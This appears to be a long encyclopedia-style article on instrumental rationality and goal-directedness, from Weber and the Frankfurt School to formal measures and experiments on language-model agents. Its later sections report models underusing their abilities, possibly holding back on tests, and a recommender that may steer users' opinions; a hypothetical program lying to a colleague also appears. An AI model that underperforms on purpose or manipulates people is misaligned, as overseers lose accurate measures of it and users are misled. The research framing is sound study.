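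Weber's definition includes weighing ends against each other as well as choosing means, and he describes two ways of weighing them. A person can choose between her ends by an absolute value and calculate only about means. Or she can treat her ends as wants that she simply has, rank them by urgency and satisfy as many as she can in that order. Weber connects this second method with the economists' principle of marginal utility, and it is close to what a decision theorist would recommend. His editor, Talcott Parsons, notes that Weber later uses *zweckrational* mainly for choosing means and intermediate ends such as money. Later critics mostly attack this narrower kind of reasoning.

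### Horkheimer on reason without ends

Max Horkheimer helped found the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists influenced by Marx. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), he distinguishes two ideas of reason. "Subjective" reason is the ability to calculate probabilities and so match the right means to a given end. "Objective" reason is an older idea, which he finds in Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists. On this view, the world itself has a rational order, and people can judge their aims by how well those aims fit it. The older idea included calculation, but only as one part of reason. On the subjective view, people can rationally compare two aims only as means to some third aim. Horkheimer places Weber on the subjective side because he reads Weber as leaving ultimate decisions outside reason.

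According to Horkheimer, people first used critical thinking to reject myths and superstitions, then applied the same criticism to justice, equality, happiness and tolerance, which earlier centuries had thought reason supported. People still pursue these aims, but they no longer believe that reason can show them to be better than their opposites. Saying that freedom is better than oppression now sounds to them like saying that red is more beautiful than blue.

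He thinks this leaves democracy exposed. In the free-market period, many people accepted institutions based on human rights because these were useful for controlling the government and keeping the peace. But powerful economic groups may later find a dictatorship more useful. If usefulness was the only argument for the institutions, nobody can then give these groups a reasoned objection, unless setting up a dictatorship would endanger their own interests. They would be foolish not to try if they had a real chance of success. The claim that dictatorship is bad would then be valid only for people who don't benefit from it.

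Bertrand Russell is Horkheimer's example of someone who wouldn't accept such conclusions. Russell denied that ethical judgements can be true or false, yet insisted that he would still see horrible things as horrible. Horkheimer admires the inconsistency, but he goes too far when he says that a consistent Russell would have to call the evil he sees an illusion. Someone who thinks that values depend on people's attitudes can still strongly oppose cruelty, just as Hubin would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values give them. But such a person can't tell the dictator's backers that they are making a mistake in reasoning. Horkheimer is more convincing about politics, where he argues that the strongest interests will settle disputes about ends if nobody expects reasons to settle them.

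Horkheimer also argues that this kind of reason defeats itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* explains that self-preservation becomes the only end left, and people lose any idea of what makes the self worth preserving. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, he and Theodor Adorno argue that scientists leave whatever they cannot calculate out of their picture of nature. People then use technology to remake the world to match this picture, and in doing so come to dominate one another and suppress their own desires.

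Horkheimer wants reason to judge ends but doesn't explain how it can. He could hardly return to Plato, because he had argued in the 1930s that human beings, whose knowledge is finite, can't know an ultimate order of things. In those writings he blamed irrational social arrangements, which more rational ones might replace. By the 1940s he was blaming reason itself, and Jürgen Habermas objected that this left him no basis for criticising society.

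### Habermas on success and understanding

Habermas (1929–2026), the leading figure in the school's second generation, looked for the missing standard in the way people talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes how his *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) separates action aimed at success from action aimed at reaching understanding. In instrumental action, someone picks the best means to her end. Strategic action is the social version, in which she gets what she wants by influencing other people, for instance by threatening or paying them. In communicative action, she makes claims that her listeners can accept or reject for reasons. Habermas holds that a speaker makes three such claims with every utterance: that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it, and that she means it.

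Suppose the user wants a colleague in Berlin to move the meeting to 11:00. If her booking program falsely tells him that every early flight is full, it is treating him as an obstacle. She could instead tell him that there may be a strike, and that it seems fair to ask because she moved the last meeting for him. He can doubt the strike, dispute the fairness of her request or question her sincerity, and she has to answer him. She still wants the later start, but Habermas allows people in communicative action to pursue their own goals, provided they do so through an agreement they seek without reservation.

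He can therefore criticise ends without appealing to a rational order in nature. People can ask whether those affected by a rule or policy would accept the reasons for it. He complains that in modern societies money and administrative power have taken over the coordination of areas of life that depend on people reaching agreement, a process he calls colonisation.

Habermas also claims that communicative action is the basic form and that strategic uses of language are parasitic on it. A lie about full flights works only because the colleague assumes the speaker is telling him the truth. The example is persuasive, but most commentators think Habermas fails to establish the general claim, partly because he defines his terms in a way that nearly assumes it. One of them, Steinhoff, argues that communicative action depends on strategic action instead. Others keep the distinction between the two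 but reject Habermas's argument.

Critics also object that Habermas describes strategic agents as self-centred. People can calculate on behalf of others and still cooperate reliably. The booking program calculates entirely for its user's benefit, and lying to the colleague on a charity's behalf would treat him no better. The distinction still holds, because it concerns how an agent deals with other people and not whose interests it serves.

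### Weizenbaum and the computer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, brought the criticism to computing. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions. To his astonishment, some people welcomed it as a first step towards automated treatment for patients who couldn't get a therapist. He responded with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to RAND's review, *A Computer and Its Man*, the book's purpose is to show that there are things computers ought not to do and research nobody ought to carry out.

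Weizenbaum criticised the "imperialism of instrumental reason"; he did not argue that AI was impossible. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, repeats the phrase and retells his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative. By arguing only about means, they helped to introduce another way of killing people.

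He took the same approach to computers. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his example of a system that interviews people applying for psychiatric help and produces their profiles, with charts and commentary. He accepted that engineers could build it but asked whether it was appropriate to hand the task to a machine. However intelligent machines became, he thought, there were "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans." The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* lists legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions he would have kept from computers.

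One of Weizenbaum's reasons was that nobody fully understands a large program. The slides give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Someone may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move. Weizenbaum also warned in 1972 that no human would any longer be responsible for the machine's output, which would make its decisions hard to contest. He also objected to presenting a program as sympathetic to a patient when it was only following instructions.

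The argument doesn't depend on the limits of computers, so a more capable program doesn't refute it. The patient who has no therapist is a harder problem. Weizenbaum's prohibition is value-rational in Weber's terms, so he can't relax it to shorten a waiting list without giving it up. But some of his reasons concern consequences, and a hospital could partly address those, for example by requiring a named psychiatrist to check each profile and take responsibility for it. That wouldn't address the pretended sympathy. Recovery rates alone can't settle whether the pretence wrongs a patient who feels better, because that depends on what people owe her.

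### Who set the goal

Similar criticisms appear in current AI ethics, sometimes without the phrase "instrumental reason". Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), dispute the idea that agency is a property an AI system has more or less of. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people ascribe agency to one another, and that ascribing it involves holding someone accountable. An accountable agent can receive praise or blame, has rights to act in certain ways, and has obligations to others.

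Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent or of agency from AI and robotics research in the mid-1990s. All six included control over behaviour and the capacity to design behaviour to accomplish something. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included an element of accountability, which was obligation. For Russell and Norvig, an agent can be autonomous no matter who defined its goal. Timaite and Castelle also object to measuring "increasing agency", which they see as turning qualities into quantities. They suspect that such talk is convenient for companies, which could blame their "agents" when something goes wrong.

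Timaite and Castelle's alternative is a kind of social licence that people can grant and withdraw. California has both granted and withdrawn such a licence for self-driving cars, within a limited domain and alongside an insurance regime. To test whether people really treat a system as an agent, Timaite and Castelle suggest asking its users whether they would blame it for a failure, consider it answerable for its actions, or give it a gift and expect one in return.

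They are persuasive about accountability, but less so when they say that agency makes no sense without it. A program's ability to find a train, buy a ticket and recover from a cancelled booking without help doesn't depend on what anyone ascribes to it. Researchers can measure that ability and need a word for it. But a high score doesn't imply that the program, rather than the company that sold it, should answer for a missed meeting.

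Applied to the booking program, this criticism shifts attention from the quality of the plan to the people who set its goal and criteria. The user typed "by 9:00", but her employer may have decided that she had to attend in person. The developer decided that the program would compare fares and arrival times, and perhaps favour airlines that pay a commission. Nobody told it to consider a video call, the emissions from the flight or the colleague who would gladly have started at 11:00. It could choose the best ticket by every measure it was given and still leave these decisions and omissions unexamined.

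### Whether a utility function can include everything

A decision theorist will reply that these omissions are faults in a particular utility function, not in expected-utility maximisation. The function can assign value to anything, including fairness, honesty and clean air. When punctuality is worth 2000 to the user, the train scores 1680 and the flight 1740. If she also cares about emissions, the designer can subtract 100 from the flight's score, lowering it to 1640, so the program will book the train.

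Weber's distinction suggests one answer. If the fare then drops from 200 to 150, the flight scores 1690 and the program books it. That suits a user who dislikes emissions, but not one who refuses to fly on principle. With a larger penalty, the program would still book a flight whose other advantages were large enough. The designer could forbid flights, but if the user wouldn't accept even a tiny chance of having to fly, whatever she stood to gain, her preferences violate the continuity axiom. Decision theorists can relax that axiom, so this is a limit of the standard theory, not of every formal theory of choice.

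The critics' other answer is that the calculation cannot determine how much emissions should count, just as it cannot for punctuality. Fares and arrival times are already numerical, so a designer in a hurry will include them and leave out whatever is hard to measure, in effect giving it a value of zero. Decision theorists can accept all this because their theory takes preferences as given. The criticism therefore applies less to the theory than to a company or ministry that treats a high score as proof that it pursued the right goal.

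Habermas would add that the colleague had no say in any of the numbers. The designer could give the colleague's agreement a value of 50, but that would reward the program for obtaining it by whatever means scored best, including lying that flights were full. A penalty for lying would remove that incentive, but the designer would still decide alone how much honesty towards the colleague is worth. Habermas would have the people affected debate these values and try to agree on them. That is too slow for a single train ticket, and they may never agree, but it is reasonable to demand it of a system that allocates hospital appointments to a whole city.

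## How instrumental rationality relates to goal-directed behaviour

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. It differs from instrumental rationality, since a system can have a goal and pursue it badly. The two are easy to confuse because people usually infer someone's ends from what she does to reach them. A system can also produce a good result without representing that result anywhere. For example, a system that allocates hospital appointments can advance a ministry's targets without having any of its own, because it may only apply rules that somebody wrote.

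### Four cases

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room stays warm, so the thermostat's behaviour is directed at an outcome. But the thermostat doesn't choose between means. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would keep the heater running while the room got colder.

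A traditional chess program searches through its possible moves and the opponent's replies for a line that leads to a strong position. It represents a goal and selects means to it. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* uses tic-tac-toe to explain how a program can also play well without doing either. One program works out the best move from the rules, while another looks up each position in a table of moves. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second now loses to almost anyone, because its table produced good moves under the old rules without representing the goal of winning.

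Someone who wants to quit smoking but keeps buying cigarettes has the opposite problem. She has told her friends, she pays for nicotine patches and she regrets every packet, so it is hard to deny that she has the goal. She may not be strictly incoherent, since she may believe she still has time. But if every month goes the same way, she is pursuing her goal badly. Such cases must be possible if instrumental irrationality is possible.

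A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser. If a user asks it to get her to Berlin by 9:00, it may write a plan, compare tickets and try a second website when the first one fails. This resembles the chess program's search. But the model might only be reproducing a sequence of steps that was common in its training text, which would make it more like the table. One successful booking doesn't show which of these is happening. A better test would be to tell the agent that the "confirm" button on this website cancels bookings, and see whether it stops pressing the button.

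Having a goal doesn't imply being instrumentally rational. Whether the reverse holds depends on the definition of instrumental rationality. If it is just means-end coherence, it only prohibits a faulty combination of intentions and beliefs, so a rock, which has neither, never violates it. If an instrumentally rational agent is one that has ends and takes suitable means to them, it has goals by definition, though they may be so minor that they explain little of its behaviour. It is less obvious whether an expected-utility maximiser must have goals, and AI researchers have argued most about this case.

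### Goals as predictions and goals as representations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of ascribing goals to a system without knowing how it works inside. An observer who takes the "intentional stance" treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, quotes Dennett's view that any system, "whatever its innards," is an intentional system if one can predict and explain its behaviour in this way.

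The stance works well on a chess program, since an opponent who has never seen the code can use it to predict that the program will take an undefended queen. According to Dung in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the stance adds nothing for a pocket calculator, because a calculator doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. The thermostat falls in between. "It is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" is a correct summary, but anyone who knows the two switching temperatures can predict everything the thermostat does without it, including its failure with the altered heater.

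On this view, having goals requires some instrumental rationality, because the observer finds a system's goals by assuming that it pursues them sensibly. This makes the smoker hard to interpret. An observer who treats her as a rational person who wants to quit will wrongly predict every morning that she will walk past the shop. An observer who treats her as a rational person who wants to smoke can't explain the patches. The observer could ascribe both desires to her and add that the craving is stronger in the morning, but this amounts to a theory of when she departs from her long-term aim.

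The rival view is that a goal must be an internal state that guides action. In the standard philosophical theory, as Popa describes it, someone takes coffee from the cupboard because she wants a cup and believes there is coffee there. On this theory, nothing would cause the action if she had no representation of the coffee. The tic-tac-toe table therefore has no goal on this view, however well it plays.

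Dung combines the two views by distinguishing levels of goal-directedness. A system has goals in a minimal sense if ascribing them helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour, and in this sense even bacteria have goals. A higher level requires what psychologists call goal-directed control, in which the system represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose an action. A system with habitual control has learned only which actions tend to turn out well in which situations. For example, a booking program with goal-directed control might store that the night train reaches Berlin by 9:00 and that arriving on time has a value of 1000, whereas one with habitual control might have learned only to buy the cheapest ticket.

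Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubts that either Dennett's intentional stance or utility theory is enough to predict what advanced AI will do. Utility functions can describe practically any behaviour, so learning that a system maximises one doesn't narrow down what to expect. The intentional stance works when the observer already has a good idea of the system's likely goals, but nobody has that for a new neural network with a trillion parameters. He also objects that neither approach accounts for a system that pursues a goal but doesn't take the best actions. He would instead look at how the system thinks. Kenton and colleagues list his six marks of a goal-directed system: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing plans by their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. Each is a matter of degree. A satellite navigator that sends drivers around a traffic jam chooses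 by outcomes to a limited extent, but it would score low on most of the others.

Ngo acknowledges that looking inside a system has its own difficulty. Some researchers define an optimiser as a system that searches for options that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents, but it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. His criticism of the intentional stance is not decisive. An observer who can't guess a network's goal can test many candidates and keep the one that best predicts the network's behaviour, and she can allow for mistakes by assuming that the network pursues its goal imperfectly. His criticism of utility functions is harder to answer.

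### A utility function for any behaviour

The argument that utility functions fit everything is due to Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He was responding to people who reasoned that a very intelligent system would avoid exploitable inconsistencies such as those behind money pumps, that it would therefore look like an expected-utility maximiser, and that it would therefore be dangerous. Shah rejects the last step. Take any policy π, which determines an action for every possible history of events h, and define a utility function that rewards the system for doing exactly what π does:

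$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy earns one point at every step, and any departure from it costs at least a point. So the policy maximises U perfectly.

Suppose a faulty booking program reloads the timetable page 40 times and then shuts down. Shah's utility function gives one point for each step that matches what the program actually does, so the program scores 40 out of 40. If it had bought a ticket at any step, it would have scored at most 39. The program is therefore an ideal utility maximiser, yet nobody would say that its behaviour is directed at a goal.

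Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because most of its axioms concern gambles, while Shah's construction assumes that an observer sees only actions whose results are certain. In that setting, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences, and the observer can always satisfy them by ranking whatever happened above the alternatives. Shah's argument shows that a system can be *describable* as a utility maximiser without being goal-directed. He argues only against the claim that intelligence alone makes a system goal-directed, and treats whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate question. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants the logical point. That point is compatible with Grace's argument that pressure to remove inconsistencies tends to make systems more goal-directed, since a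 tendency can exist without a logical guarantee.

### Ruling out trivial functions

One repair is to let utility depend only on the system's final state, whereas Shah's function rewards actions directly. Some behaviour then no longer fits. *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows that, in a simple setting, a policy is optimal for some ranking of final states if its choices between those states are consistent. Suppose a program can reach either Berlin or Hamburg from two different starting points, and it goes to Berlin from one and to Hamburg from the other. If utility depends only on the final city, both choices can be optimal only if the cities have equal utility, and then any other choice between them would be optimal too.

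This restriction also excludes some real goals. A traveller who refuses to fly on principle cares how she gets to Berlin as well as whether she gets there. To describe her, the observer has to let the utility function depend on actions again, and then needs another way to exclude the function for reloading a page.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound and proposes a second repair, which is to ask whether a utility function gives an observer a good model of the system. If a system behaves erratically, Shah's function is just a list of what it did in each situation, so constructing it requires already knowing the behaviour. By contrast, "It wants to win at chess" is a short description that predicts thousands of moves. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* makes a similar point about a robot that finds blue things and shoots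 them with a laser. The robot follows its program and isn't minimising anything. One could keep adding exceptions to its supposed goal, such as one for holograms, but this would be like fitting an ever more complicated curve to a set of data.

Simplicity isn't enough, however. "Reload the page" is a very short description, and so is "choose actions that begin with the letter A." A simple utility function can also misrepresent what an irrational agent wants. The smoker's purchases fit the theory that she wants to quit but has a weak will. They also fit the theory that she wants to smoke and is perfectly rational, or that she always does the opposite of what serves her goals. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing more behaviour and preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to pick out the right theory.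 An observer has to assume something about how rational the agent is before working out what it wants.

A third repair is to look at how a system behaves in new situations. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that ascribing a goal to a system means predicting how it will act when circumstances change. The two tic-tac-toe programs fit the same utility function until the rules change, after which "trying to win" predicts the behaviour of only one of them.

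### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues formally define an agent as anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

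Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The researcher now changes one fact at a time and lets the mouse learn about each change over repeated trials. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the mouse does better by choosing left. If the cheese stays where it was but the mouse slips 75% of the time, it also does better by choosing left, because it will probably slide to the right. A mouse that switches in both cases is adapting to the consequences of its choice.

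The method also separates final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the researcher makes the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it lands. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means. Suppose instead that the researcher removes any further effects of getting the cheese. If the mouse still adapts to changes in how it gets the cheese, the cheese is its final goal. As a check, the researcher can make the mouse's choice of direction have no effect at all. If that choice is a real decision, it should then stop responding to such changes.

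Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally after each change. The proof therefore covers only ideally rational agents, which excludes the smoker. The procedure can still detect an imperfectly rational agent if the agent's goal matters enough to alter its behaviour. If the smoker bought fewer cigarettes after learning that her patches didn't work while she smoked, that would be some evidence that she wants to quit.

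Under the definition, a thermostat by itself isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have wired it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally doesn't adapt. This conclusion is less secure for language-model agents. Their weights are also frozen, but an agent that reads that the "confirm" button now cancels bookings can change what it does without retraining.

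The procedure can expose hidden influence. Designers worried that a content recommender might get more clicks by pushing users towards extreme opinions, which are easier to predict. One proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model was probably built from data on how past users reacted to recommendations. If users reacted differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system may therefore still be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

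The answers depend on which variables the researcher includes. If she leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's position, the procedure will label position as the final goal.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) want to measure how goal-directed a system is, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They also object that Kenton and colleagues don't define which variables count as "mechanisms", the changeable facts about how the world works. One can describe the same mouse with or without such variables, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the description that has them. MacDermott and colleagues return to Dennett's idea that a goal is real to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour.

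Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, works as follows. The researcher chooses a decision to study and a utility function that the system might be pursuing. She then constructs a range of imaginary agents that pursue this utility with different degrees of competence. At each level of competence, she uses the agent whose choices are otherwise as random as possible, so that she assumes nothing about it except how well it does. She finds the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system's choices and compares its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision with n options, the score is

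$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\beta}(D\mid S)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

D is the decision, S is the situation in which the system makes it, and π<sub>β</sub> is the imaginary agent with competence β. This agent chooses by the same formula that designers use to model people's imperfect choices.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting imaginary mouse also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.69. On average, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the real mouse's move is

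$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx -0.50$$

Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling all the utilities changes nothing, since halving β compensates.

The measure allows for an agent that pursues a goal badly. If the smoker walks past the shop on 80% of mornings, her score for avoiding cigarettes is 0.19, and if she buys a packet on half of them, it is zero. But if she buys one every morning, her score rises to 0.69, as high as if she had quit. This is because β can be negative, so behaviour that perfectly defeats a goal is as predictable from that goal as behaviour that perfectly achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score. Even with that change, her purchases alone make her look devoted to smoking, and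 we can't infer from them the goal she is failing to reach.

The measure deals with Shah's argument by limiting what the utility function can depend on. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero for the goal of getting cheese. It scores 0.69 for the goal of going left, and any system whose actions aren't random gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals that concern the system's effects. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. For an agent that takes instructions, the goal should also depend on the instruction. A program that sends some users to Berlin and others to Hamburg may not look directed at either city, but it looks strongly directed at the city each user asked for.

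Researchers tested a measure of goal-directedness in a small simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off course onto a cliff. Measured against the designers' reward, the agent scored 2.4 when it moved at random one time in ten and 0.2 when it did so half the time. In a second experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal. An optimal agent's score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better.

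A low score shows only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, because the system might be strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure. The researcher must also be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be impractical in complicated settings. The measure covers only the situations a system actually encounters, so researchers can't use it to distinguish a real goal from one that happens to coincide with it there. Kenton and colleagues' experiments are better suited to making this distinction.

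The two methods also treat instrumental goals differently. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the nearer thing as towards the more distant one. If the booking program can affect its user's arrival only through the ticket it buys, it will score at least as high for tickets as for arrivals. Researchers therefore don't have to wait for distant results to find signs of a goal, but the score doesn't show which of the two is the final goal. Kenton and colleagues' method could test this by telling the program that tickets no longer affect when the user arrives, then checking whether it still prefers some tickets to others.

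### Goal-directedness among other dimensions of agency

Dung treats goal-directedness as only one of five dimensions of agency, because a high score for it leaves out much of what a system can do. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without being prompted and to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning involves making decisions that depend on one another over time. Intentionality means acting for reasons, which Dung thinks a system does if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

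One system can rank higher than another on some of these dimensions and lower on others, so the question of which has more agency may have no answer. A chess program can plan many moves ahead but affects nothing beyond the game, while a thermostat changes the temperature of a real room but doesn't plan or learn. A chatbot has little autonomy or efficacy because it acts only when prompted and produces only text. Giving the same model a browser and a payment card increases its efficacy even if its goals don't change. The smoker ranks high on all five dimensions, so her failure looks like irrationality rather than a missing ability.

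Goal-directed behaviour involves instrumental reasoning mainly when it requires planning. Dung holds that a planning system must have learned to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it can treat an outcome as good because of what it makes possible later. A bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical is goal-directed in the minimal sense, but it doesn't need to do anything now for the sake of a later step. So a system can have goals but no capacity for instrumental reasoning, in which case it is neither good nor bad at it.

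### Whose goals they are

Popa accepts that AI systems can pursue goals but argues that the goals belong to people. Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn to recognise a warning sign that nobody programmed into it and suggest that the user call a helpline. The program has adopted an aim for this conversation, but that aim serves the designers' larger aim of improving the user's health. In her view, any goal an AI system sets for itself is a sub-goal of this kind. An animal's goals can be explained by survival and reproduction, whereas a machine's depend on a research programme that people set up to solve their own problems.

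Suppose a program classifies its user as recovered too early, and the user falls ill again. Popa argues that the program has failed at its task when measured against the human goal, and that the responsibility lies with its designers and possibly with the professionals who judged it suitable for that user. Some philosophers say that nobody is responsible when a system learns behaviour that its makers couldn't foresee, but Popa replies that this gap in responsibility appears only if one ignores the human goal.

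Dung's account of autonomy suggests a reply. He counts a system as highly autonomous if it can develop goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it, as a cat acquires new preferences during its life. Training can produce such goals by accident. For example, the booking program learned to buy the cheapest ticket and keeps doing so when the cheap trains run late. If this is a goal at all, neither the designer nor the user chose it, and it isn't a sub-goal of punctuality, since the program pursues it even when it leads to late arrivals.

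Popa can answer that the program is malfunctioning, and that people should judge it by the goal its designers built it to serve. That is a good way to decide who should compensate a stranded traveller. But predicting which ticket the program will buy tomorrow requires knowing what it learned, and the designers' intentions may be misleading.

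## Tests of goal pursuit in language models

Most experiments on language models give the model a goal in the prompt and check whether it takes suitable steps to achieve it. The success rate alone is a poor measure of instrumental rationality, because a model can also fail for lack of ability. A program asked to book a trip with a 9:00 arrival might fail because it can't read timetables. If it can read them but stopped after the first page, its failure is a failure of instrumental rationality.

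### Ability and its use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each R is an average result on the task. R<sub>actual</sub> is the model's result, R<sub>random</sub> is the result it would get by picking actions at random, and R<sub>best</sub> is the best result an agent with the same abilities could get. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

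Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of five blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. One model measures blocks accurately enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm, so its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A second model measures less accurately and could average at most 15.8 cm. If it reaches that average, it scores 1, although its towers are shorter than the first model's. Like Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the measure is relative to what the agent is able to do.

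The experiments use a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of around 10%. In one task, it has to build the tallest two-block tower. In another, it is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible, which requires reasoning but no measuring. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one and each status message has a 20% chance of coming with a distracting Wikipedia passage. The last task also withholds the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

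Everitt and colleagues inferred the models' abilities by setting each component as a separate task: estimating one block's height, listing possible arrangements, evaluating an arrangement, picking the best one and building a specified one. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that made errors of the same size as the models' but combined the components properly. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

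Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, usually because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the greater length of the larger tasks didn't explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. This resembles means-end incoherence but doesn't meet the strict definition, because with luck a single set of readings might have been enough.

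Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below its estimated best.

The method assumes that a model works at full ability on the short tasks. If it holds back there too, its score will be too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, but a developer may have trained the model to keep its outputs short as well. A model that balances brevity against accuracy could be taking suitable means to both goals together.

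Everitt and colleagues queried these models in March and April 2025, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones. More recent models still don't do their best work by default. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. Three other models compared the texts without being told which prompt had produced them. Urging the models to do well improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the texts written with this urging won about 77% of comparisons. Most kinds of text also became longer, and the judges tended to choose longer texts, so part of the gain may be padding.

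Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and then carry out their choice. For the same amount of output, the models generally chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was larger in more capable models. Measuring a block repeatedly is also tedious, so a similar tendency might explain the block results, though this is a guess. Choosing the shorter of two permitted tasks isn't itself a failure to pursue a given goal, since the model may still convert every temperature on the shorter list.

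### Looking inside the model

An agent that walks into a dead end may have stopped pursuing its goal, or it may be heading for the goal with a wrong map, and observers can't easily tell which by watching it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal activity. It studies GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internals are open to researchers.

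The model received a text drawing of a square grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and the model made ten attempts at each grid. An attempt ended in failure if it took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route.

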